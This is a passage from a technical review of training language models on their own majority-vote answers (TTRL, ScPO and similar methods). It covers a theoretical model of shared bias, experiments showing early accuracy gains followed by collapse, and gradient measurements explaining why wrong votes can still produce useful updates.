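This is positive when plus is ahead and negative when minus is ahead. The push is zero for a tie, strongest when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.79, and fades as the question becomes certain. With $\eta$ for the step size and $\langle F \rangle$ for the average push over all questions, each logit changes at the rate

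$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F \rangle$$

The first term is ordinary sharpening, with a factor of $1/N$ because each question gets only its share of the updates. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which is updated on every question.

If half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, all with logits of size 0.5 (a probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer), their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. Adding 0.1 to every logit makes the plus questions more confident, so they push with a strength of 0.067, and the minus questions less confident, so they push back with only 0.047. The average push is then +0.010, so the shift towards plus grows.

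If the model starts out confident in its answers, with logits of size 2, the same shift shrinks. The push from the plus questions weakens to 0.076 because the model is more certain of their answers, while the minus questions push the other way with 0.084. The effect reverses at a logit of size 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 0.79. A shared bias therefore grows below this level of confidence and shrinks above it.

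Whether the bias grows large enough to flip any answers depends on a race. As the questions sharpen, they leave the range in which the bias can grow, but with more questions this takes longer. For questions that all start with logits of size $a$, dividing one growth rate by the other and integrating gives the total growth of the bias, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

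Here $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$, about 0.096. Suppose that random variation in sampling starts the bias at size $\delta$. The minority answers flip when growth of this kind makes it large, which happens at a critical number of questions

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Above this number, the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. The reward is then at its maximum, and accuracy is the share of questions for which that answer happens to be right.

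Ding simulated this model with real sampling and voting. The transition came at a $\Lambda$ of about 2.6, which corresponds to a critical number of about 510 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the logits have size 0.5. Simulations with those settings gave 536. Accuracy stayed near its starting value of 80 percent below the critical number, but fell to 50 percent above it, while the reward reached 0.999. Making $\lambda$ eight times as large reduced the critical number from 5,750 to 60, whereas making batches 16 times as large only roughly doubled it. The answers to questions that started with logits above 1.32 never changed, even in runs ten times as long.

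Ding set out to explain a result from He and colleagues, whose language model stayed stable when trained on up to 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. The simulated threshold of 536 looks similar, but Ding chose $\lambda$ by hand, so the similarity is not evidence for the theory. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in the model He and colleagues trained.

Shared parameters can also protect a model. If raising the model's confidence on one question also raises its confidence in its current answers to others, the whole set leaves the dangerous range sooner. When this second kind of coupling is strong enough, the equations predict no threshold, and in the simulations no run failed even with 32,768 questions. But the coupling protects whichever answers the model already prefers, including wrong ones.

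### A small network trained without labels

To test whether the mechanism works in a real network, Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each question was a list of six digits, and the answer was plus if the first three added up to more than the last three. The networks first learned the task partly from labelled examples, then continued training with a majority-vote reward.

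One design was an ordinary network, which has a strong shared direction. The other ran the same kind of network twice, the second time with the two halves of the list swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. Anything that shifts all answers equally cancels in the subtraction, so this design has almost no shared direction. Ding could then add a shared direction back in controlled amounts.

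None of the 168 runs without a shared direction ended with one answer dominating, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared direction. Because the comparison changes little else, this is good evidence that a shared direction causes the failure in these networks. As the theory suggests, the ordinary networks failed more often with more questions and with less confident starting models. In failed runs, accuracy fell from 82 to 50 percent.

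Ding also tried to predict the failures from measurements of each network taken before this training. The main method simulated the simple model with the network's measured couplings and starting confidence. It ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but it was poorly calibrated. Its average predicted chance of failure was 46 percent, while 71 percent of the 924 runs failed. It correctly predicted whether most runs with a given setup would fail 71 percent of the time, while always predicting failure would have been correct 73 percent of the time.

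The theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias for one ordinary network, yet 17 of its 42 runs failed. In some networks the protective coupling weakened during training, which a measurement at the start cannot capture. This weakening does not explain the theory's errors for the ordinary networks, whose couplings changed much less.

Ding also tested a remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch of questions. Without it, one answer came to dominate in 7 of 8 runs. With a strong enough bonus, this happened in none of 24, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks had become confident in a balanced but arbitrary rule, because other shared directions grew once the bonus had suppressed the first. Someone without an answer key would have seen high agreement within each question and a healthy mix of answers across questions, so varied answers don't prove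 that training has gone well.

### Where the models agree and what they omit

The three models can predict very different accuracies from the same starting point. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the correct answers are evenly split between plus and minus, and the initial majority answer is right 80 percent of the time. Sharpening each question separately leads to a pass@1 of 80 percent. Moderate exploration keeps pass@1 somewhat lower because some probability stays on the minority answers. If the questions share a strong enough direction and there are enough of them, pass@1 falls to 50 percent.

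Despite this, none of the models uses the answer key. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on any question would leave every equation unchanged. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the starting model being right more often than wrong where its preferences are strongest, because nothing in the equations corrects a preference on the grounds that it is wrong. The shared bias in Ding's model can flip a wrong answer to a right one, but only by coincidence.

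All three also reduce a reply to its final answer. He and colleagues, like Hwang and Hwang, leave the influence of one question on another out of their equations, so it appears only in their experiments. Ding includes that influence, but in a form that can only push answers in a common direction or strengthen existing preferences, and Ding's tests did not include a pretrained language model. None of the equations describes a model learning a useful method of reasoning on one question and applying it to another. Yet He and colleagues saw accuracy on other problems improve after training on votes that were nearly all wrong. Explaining that requires looking at how a whole batch of updates changes the network.

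## Training experiments: early gains and later collapse

If training affected each question separately, a majority-vote reward would raise a model's accuracy to about the level that voting reached before training. In experiments with language models, accuracy often rises that far or further. In longer runs on large sets of questions, accuracy then usually falls while agreement among the model's answers keeps rising.

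### Early gains

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang and colleagues (2022) sampled many replies to each training question from PaLM-540B, kept the reasoning traces that ended in the majority answer, and trained the model to reproduce them. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScPO, which counts each sampled reply as a vote for its answer. It trains a model to prefer replies whose answers got many votes over replies whose answers got few, and gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in votes. Both methods raised scores on school maths problems.

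With TTRL, Zuo and colleagues took a new vote after every update. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500:

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 26.2 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 16.9 |

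Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model knew too little about the harder problems to learn much from them, and its votes on those problems were probably wrong more often. However, the untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on those at levels 2 to 4, so something other than difficulty must have lowered its scores.

### Whether training beats voting

Voting can raise a model's accuracy without training, so the untrained model's vote is a fairer baseline than its pass@1. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, He and colleagues used this baseline. After 100 training passes through the problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@1 of 68.1 percent, while a vote among 1,024 samples from the original model was right on 50.8 percent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9 and 37.3 percent. Larger votes would not have closed the gap, since the untrained smaller model's vote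 was right 38.4 percent of the time with only 32 samples.

Training each model to give its original majority answers more consistently could not have produced these scores. On some problems, the leading answer almost certainly changed from wrong to right. But the gains over voting are only about five problems for the larger model and three or four for the smaller one. They may also depend on the training settings, because Zuo and colleagues first obtained 40.2 percent with the same 7B model, which is lower than the 50.8 percent from voting.

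Vakada and colleagues made a similar comparison while changing very little of the model. They froze Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained only one vector for each of the 28 layers, about 100,000 numbers in total. Each vector shifts its layer's output by the same amount whatever the question, so this kind of training is better suited to changing general habits than to storing answers. On MATH-500, after 200 steps with a majority-vote reward, accuracy in percent was:

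| Model | Untrained, one reply | Untrained, majority vote | Vectors trained, one reply | All parameters trained, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 | 65.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

For the general model, voting without training provides about nine tenths of the gain from training the vectors, but for the maths model it provides only about two fifths. The vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems from the MATH collection, from 46.3 to 70.9 percent for the general model and from 52.5 to 75.4 percent for the maths model. The models had therefore learned more than the winning answers to the 500 training questions.

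An answer that wins the majority only after training may have appeared in the model's samples before, since a correct answer can turn up in one sample out of ten and still lose every large vote. A rise in pass@k at large $k$ would be better evidence that the model can solve problems it previously could not.

### What else could explain the gains

Vakada and colleagues repeated their training with a gold reward, which is based on trusted answers. If a model improves because its votes are right, this reward should help it at least as much as the majority-vote reward. When they trained only the vectors, the gold reward did slightly worse, reaching 75.5 percent for the general model and 77.3 percent for the maths model. When they trained all the parameters, it did better, reaching 87.9 and 85.1 percent.

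The largest difference, 10.9 points for the general model, probably overstates the value of correct labels. Training and testing used the same 500 problems, so a model with billions of trainable parameters could have memorized some of the answers that earned the gold reward. The vectors performed about as well with labels from votes as with labels from an answer key, which suggests that much of their gain came from general changes that either kind of label encourages.

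Some rewards raise scores even though they contain no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues (2025) found this with random rewards and rewards for wrong answers on Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rewards sometimes worked as well as gold rewards, but that methods that succeed on one family of models often fail on another. A Qwen model's improvement under a majority-vote reward is therefore weak evidence that the votes were correct.

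Rahman and colleagues tested wrong labels more systematically. They sampled 96 replies to a question and used the most frequent wrong answer as the label. Qwen models trained on maths or science kept their gains with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. A mistaken vote would supply similar labels.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with correct labels on eight maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 29.7 points by the time the training reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems was 2 points behind at the same step. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose by 7.3 points and pass@16 by 16.7. A model cannot learn much mathematics from eight answers, so it must have had most of the ability already. A large early gain on MATH-500 evidently requires very little information about which answers are right.

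Models can also gain by learning the answer format. A grading program marks a reply wrong if it cannot find the final answer, even when the right number appears in the text. A vote counts only answers the program can extract, so rewarding the majority teaches the model to format its answers correctly, even when they are wrong. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the output format. Poor formatting might also explain why the model Zuo et al. trained started with such a low score on the easiest problems.

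Vakada and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect when they tested their method on questions about diagrams. Accuracy rose from 73.6 to 78.3 percent, partly because the grading program failed to find an answer in far fewer responses. On a set of questions about audio, about two thirds of the gain came from questions that required counting speech sounds. Accuracy on those rose by 15.1 points, compared with 1.4 points on the other 847 questions, which could be random variation between runs.

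A model may also have seen the test problems before. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and He and colleagues cite possible data contamination as one reason for comparing model families. If a model has memorized an answer but gives it in only some samples, training on votes can make it give that answer more often. Testing on the 4,500 other MATH problems does not rule this out, because they come from the same public collection.

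### Longer training

Most of these experiments were short or used few questions. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three school contests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, training with the majority-vote reward worked as well as training with a gold reward, or slightly better. Later, the model's majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy on the contests fell.

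They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of samples for which the majority-vote reward equals the gold reward. In the problem about Henry's ride, if the correct answer, 25, gets five of the eight votes, the two rewards match for every sample and reward accuracy is 1. If 40 gets five votes, 25 gets two and 15 gets one, the rewards match only for the sample that answered 15, so reward accuracy is 1/8. If all eight samples answer 40, reward accuracy is 0.

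He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the penalty for drift and the number of updates between votes. Accuracy eventually declined in nearly every setting. The model still collapsed when the most stable choices were combined, at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Some settings made the model collapse much sooner. When it was updated in many small steps on the same round of votes, it collapsed within 20 steps, probably because the votes no longer described its current answers. Drawing more samples for each question's vote also led to earlier collapse. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data.

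A larger vote makes the label more repeatable but doesn't necessarily make training safer, because it removes only random error. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote also strengthens the push towards the majority, so the model converges on its systematic errors sooner.

Other rewards fail in different ways. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. A reward equal to the probability of the whole reply led to very short replies, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and a reply of 100 tokens only 0.00003. Two rewards that averaged confidence over the reply avoided this problem but led to repetition,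 since a model can predict the next word very confidently when it is repeating a phrase.

This order of stability does not hold in all experiments. Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tested. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, it collapsed after about 200 steps, while training on the majority-vote reward remained stable.

### Correct reasoning that ends in zero

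Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had already found that prolonged training on rewards from a model's own output can end in collapse. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward, and its scores improved for a while before falling after about 500 steps. They printed two of the model's replies from step 846, which show what a collapsed model may write.

One problem was to prepare a sucrose solution with a given concentration using 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that 0.2 moles of sucrose, at 342 grams per mole, has a mass of 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other problem was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance that grows with speed, $k\omega$. The speed stops rising when the two are equal, at $\omega = \tau_0/k$. The model derived this expression correctly but again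 answered 0.

Both replies earned the full reward because every other sample also ended in 0. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so it did not penalize an answer that contradicted the reasoning. Once all the samples for every question end in 0, the majority-vote reward can no longer move the model away from that answer.

In these two replies, the model could still do the science but no longer used the result. Someone without an answer key could have noticed the problem by comparing answers across questions or by reading the reasoning. It would be easier to miss if it affected only one type of question. One of the models that Vakada and colleagues trained answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people in a picture. This added one correct answer overall, so the model's total score didn't reveal the failure.

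Ding's model with shared parameters describes this kind of failure, in which a preference for one answer spreads across questions. The two replies are consistent with the model, but they do not show how the preference for 0 began.

### The number of training questions

In 600-step runs with 32 problems per step, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems were stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same result for 32 problems and for 512. This is the opposite of what we would expect if collapse came from training too long on the same questions, since a small set should then collapse first.

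Each run used 19,200 problem presentations, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the 512-problem set, and about once in the largest. Repetition of individual problems therefore cannot explain the collapse, and influence between problems is a more likely cause.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, leaving its general behaviour mostly intact. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half that of the run with 512 problems. But the smallest run also quickly reached near-unanimous agreement, and unanimous groups produce no update, so the model may have stayed stable partly because training had almost stopped.

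The same explanation could apply to TTRL, which usually trains on a small test set. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. They consider this a safe use of the reward. That seems reasonable for the sizes they tested, in the sense that accuracy does not collapse, but the model can still settle on wrong answers to some of the problems.

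He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding replies to which the model itself assigned high probability. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its greedy answer was correct. Two other answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. This is close to what the sharpening theorem predicts, so the larger changes in other experiments probably depend on transfer between questions.

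### Which models last longest

The starting model has a large effect on when collapse occurs. He et al. found that reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B was near zero by step 200, while it stayed above 0.8 for a model of the same size trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. A version further trained on example answers lasted longer but also collapsed.

They propose using this difference to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning with a gold reward. Their measure, the model collapse step, is the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from training with a gold reward. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring the collapse step for all seven models took 1.19 billion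 tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

The evidence for the measure is still limited. In the fast version of the test, three models collapsed at steps 14 to 22 and the other four at steps 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between these two groups. Measuring reward accuracy also requires an answer key to compare with the model's votes, although He and colleagues say that the test needs no trusted answers. Someone without a key would have to find another sign of collapse.

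Rahman and colleagues varied the starting model directly. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths prompts, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only, and then applied a majority-vote reward. The reward improved the versions trained on full traces but not those trained on solutions alone. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains, but only for versions trained on full traces.

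They attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning supports the final answer. In their experiments with a gold reward, Llama's correct answers to maths problems were much more likely than Qwen's to come with reasoning that didn't support them. Another language model judged the reasoning, and a small human check showed fair agreement with its judgements. If the explanation is right, it also matters for voting, because agreement among samples is better evidence of correctness when it results from their reasoning.

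The models in these studies are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems come from mathematics. Within this range, larger models were not more resistant to collapse. In the runs by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an eight-billion-parameter maths model collapsed sooner than a three-billion-parameter version. The comparisons between settings are good evidence about what speeds up collapse in such models, but a poor basis for predicting when, or whether, a much larger model would collapse on other kinds of task.

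### Right answers that disappear from the samples

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through TTRL training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with 64 samples per vote.

Overall, on 44.5 percent of the problems, the models could already produce right answers, and training mainly made those answers more frequent. The models could also solve another 21.6 percent at first but became less accurate on them. Only 0.7 percent went from unsolvable to solved, which is the kind of change that would raise pass@k. Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 52.9 to 89.1 percent, yet only 0.4 percent of those problems counted as newly learned.

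Lin and colleagues emphasize that problems that got worse outnumber newly learned ones by 31 to 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a problem counts as newly learned only if the model had no success on it at the start, but counts as worse if accuracy simply fell. It leaves out the many problems on which a model went from sometimes right to almost always right.

The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was damaged most. It became less accurate on 53.8 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. But the exact size of Llama's losses is doubtful because the reported figures conflict. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 percentage points on average, which would lower accuracy over the whole set by about 34 points, and no other group of problems gained enough to offset this. Yet the reported pass@1 rose from 43.9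 to 52.1 percent. The two results may come from different checkpoints or methods of measurement.

Lin and colleagues looked at the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong. Early on, the right answer won the vote on these problems about 58 percent of the time, but by the final third of training it almost never won. Once a wrong answer had become dominant, the model rarely returned to the right one. They call the early period, when right answers are still common enough to win, the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window".

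During this period, the majority answer often changes from one step to the next. The flip rate is the share of problems on which it changes, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key. For Llama on MATH-500, right answers made up 41.1 percent of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3 percent after it fell. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on a right answer, so a fall shows only that the vote has become stable.

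Lin and colleagues used this signal in a modified method called TTRL-Guard. It reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where one answer has come to dominate after a period of competition. The average pass@1 over four sets of maths problems rose for all three models:

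| Model | Untrained (%) | TTRL (%) | TTRL-Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The most striking improvement was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 24.1 percent with TTRL-Guard and 15.6 percent with TTRL. The difference is equivalent to two or three of the contest's 30 problems. TTRL-Guard also has no way to check whether the minority answer it protects is right. It delays the point at which one answer takes over, which helps only if the right answer eventually becomes dominant.

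### Agreement between programs

Two programs can look different and still do the same thing, so a vote on computer code has to compare what the programs do. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward based on this comparison. The method samples several programs for the same task, runs them on the same generated inputs, and finds the most common output for each input. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it returns the most common output.

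Suppose a model writes eight programs to decide whether a year is a leap year. Five only check whether the year is divisible by 4. The other three also handle the exception for years such as 1900, which was not a leap year. If the inputs are 1900, 2023, 2024 and 2026, the five faulty programs match the majority on every input and score 1. The three correct programs differ from the majority on 1900 and score 3/4. If none of the inputs falls under the exception, the correct and faulty programs all receive the same reward of 1.

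*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* acknowledges both problems. More inputs would make differences between programs easier to find, but the vote would still favour a bug that most of them share. Running the code provides some information that a vote on maths answers lacks, because a program that crashes gets no credit for that input. But a program that runs normally and returns the wrong result can still get full credit if enough others make the same mistake.

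## Gradient measurements: why wrong votes can still teach

Models trained on majority votes also improve on questions outside the training set, sometimes even when the votes were wrong. A vote adds no information about its own question, since the winning answer is usually the one the model already preferred. If questions did not affect each other, training on votes could only make the model more likely to repeat those answers. Comparing the parameter updates produced by votes with those produced by trusted answers partly explains the wider improvement.

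### Training on wrong majorities

He et al. tested an extreme case. From about 17,000 maths problems, they picked 32 on which the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems with a majority-vote reward and eight samples per vote. At a few early steps, the majority answer happened to be right on one or two of the 32 problems. After step 100 it was wrong on all of them, and the model was converging on its mistakes. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

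They also did six separate training runs, each on a single problem. The reward was the model's own confidence in a reply, and the highest-scoring reply was usually wrong. Even so, the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But both had also changed from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained on them directly. The model was probably already close to the right answer on both, so they are a weak test of transfer.

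Neither experiment controlled for learning the answer format, but Zhu and Kang (2026) did in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labelled with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They started with a larger dataset that other researchers had used and removed the 16.4 percent of labels that failed a stricter check, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. After training, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct labels and no better than with a reward that required only an answer in the expected box. For every k above 1, pass@k was lower than the untrained model's.

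Wrong labels can therefore raise scores without teaching any mathematics. But every label in that run was wrong, while real votes mix right and wrong ones. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong labels with right ones, the loss in accuracy depended on the proportion of wrong labels. With 10 percent wrong, accuracy was only 1.5 points lower than with all-correct labels.

### Right rewards from wrong votes

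Zuo and colleagues suggest an explanation that applies within a single question. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its votes were right only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the individual rewards matched the gold reward. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of its samples. When the vote picks a wrong answer, any different wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, as it should, which the paper calls a "Lucky Hit".

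The majority-vote reward can match the gold reward on most samples and still produce a different update, so a fair comparison of the two has to include the updates. Suppose three of 16 samples agree on a wrong answer, and the other 13 each give a different wrong answer. The two rewards match for those 13 samples, or 81 percent of the group. But the gold reward is 0 for all 16 samples and so produces no update, while the majority-vote reward makes the wrong answer shared by the three samples more probable.

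### Scoring the same samples twice

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, made this comparison. For their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, they sampled 16 replies to each of 256 maths problems. For every reply they stored the gradient of its log-probability. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which changed the cosines between gradients by less than 0.004. (A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

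An update sums these gradients over the batch, each weighted by its reply's advantage, so a different reward changes only the weights. Wilson and colleagues could therefore calculate the gold update and the vote update from the same replies. The two updates differ only because of questions where the majority answer is wrong, since the rewards are identical on all others.

They split the vote update, $G_{\text{vote}}$, into a part along the gold update, $G_{\text{gold}}$, and a part perpendicular to it:

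$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$, called shrinkage, shortens the step, much as a lower learning rate would. Only the perpendicular part $E_\perp$, called misdirection, turns the update away from the gold direction. In the untrained model, shrinkage was slightly negative, at −0.055, so the vote moved the model a little further along the gold direction than the gold reward did. Misdirection was 0.43 times as long as the gold update, so the angle between the vote update and the gold update was 22 degrees. By step 20 of training on votes, shrinkage was 0.02, misdirection was 0.24, and the angle was 14 degrees.

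### Why unrelated errors cancel

Misdirection can be small even when many votes are wrong because of how vectors add. Take $B$ vectors of typical length $s$, and let $\rho$ be their average alignment, which is the average cosine between pairs if all have the same length. The length of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\| = s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

If the vectors have no common direction, $\rho$ is 0 and the length of their sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$, as in a random walk. With even a weak common direction, the length grows almost in proportion to $B$ once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$.

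Wilson and colleagues found that gold gradients share such a direction. On questions where the untrained model's majority was right, the average cosine between two questions' gold gradients was 0.022. On questions with a wrong majority it was 0.007. The errors introduced by votes had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002 in these two groups, about the same as gradients from a random reward. (The first group has some errors because the classification used separate samples.)

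Suppose that 100 of 256 votes are wrong and that each wrong vote adds an error as long as one question's gold gradient. With $\rho$ at 0.022 for the gold gradients, the lengths of the sums are:

| Questions | Wrong votes | Gold signal | Unrelated errors | Errors as aligned as the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 | 41 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 400 | 155 | 20 | 63 |

With four times as many questions, unrelated errors fall from 24 to 13 percent of the signal, but aligned errors fall only from 43 to 40 percent. No batch size would bring aligned errors below 39 percent.

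### Correcting for the choice of questions

The cosine between a vote update and a gold update needs a standard of comparison, because two gold updates computed from different questions also disagree. Wilson and colleagues split the questions into random halves and calculated three cosines between halves: vote with gold ($X$), gold with gold ($Y$) and vote with vote ($Z$). They then applied Spearman's correction for attenuation, with the two self-agreements in place of reliabilities:

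$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

The result estimates what the cosine between the two updates would be with an unlimited batch. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $X$ was only 0.360, but $Y$ was 0.371 and $Z$ was 0.352, so the corrected cosine is $0.360/\sqrt{0.371 \times 0.352}$, or about 1.00. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors are unrelated, and comparing updates from different questions helps to meet that assumption.

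| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

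Values above 1 come from sampling error. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the interval excludes angles above about 9 degrees. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the interval includes angles up to 23 degrees.

These figures leave out questions on which every sample got the same gold reward, because the gold update is zero there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 questions, and the reported counts imply that the model got every sample wrong on all 92. The vote still produces an update on many such questions. Including them left the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but increased misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes on questions far beyond the model's ability therefore add a lot of noise, but that noise apparently has little common direction.

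### The same number of mistakes, arranged differently

Wilson and colleagues tested whether it matters which rewards are wrong, apart from how many. Using one set of replies from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped the gold rewards either at random or by length. The length version flipped the same share of rewards, taking the reward away from the longest correct replies and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

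| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Answer with the most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |

Random flips shorten the expected update without changing its direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of rewards is flipped, the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the gold update, so flipping 20 percent of rewards leaves 60 percent of its length. The length rule favours short replies on every question, so its errors add up. At 30 percent, its expected update points slightly away from the gold direction.

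The flips only roughly imitate wrong votes, because they affect each reply independently, while a wrong vote causes correlated errors across several replies to the same question. The majority-vote row is more direct evidence, but only 7.5 percent of its rewards differ from the gold rewards.

Two sets of labels with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different effects. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the trained model's replies with the untrained model's majority answers. These labels were right on 33 percent of questions, and the current model's votes on 35 percent. But the untrained model's labels produced only 63 percent of the gold update's length, while the current votes produced 98 percent.

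Training experiments mostly support the distinction between random and shared mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors change how fast a model learns, and that the speed depends on the share of right answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded. For random flips, this difference is also $1-2\varepsilon$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with 30 percent flipped, so an update that points the right way on average does not guarantee that training will succeed.

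### Errors within a question and across questions

A model can make the same mistake consistently on one question and unrelated mistakes on others. If it usually overlooks Henry's second stop, its samples will keep agreeing on the wrong answer, 40, and adding more samples will make that answer more certain to win the vote. On another question, the same model may misread a unit or drop a minus sign. The updates that reward these different mistakes may have no common direction.

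| Type of error | Example | Effect of more samples per vote | Effect of more questions per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance result of one vote | 40 wins although 25 is more probable | Becomes rarer | Averages out |
| Systematic on one question only | The model usually overlooks Henry's second stop | Remains | Averages out |
| Shared by many questions | The model favours short replies, or the answer 0 | Remains | Remains |

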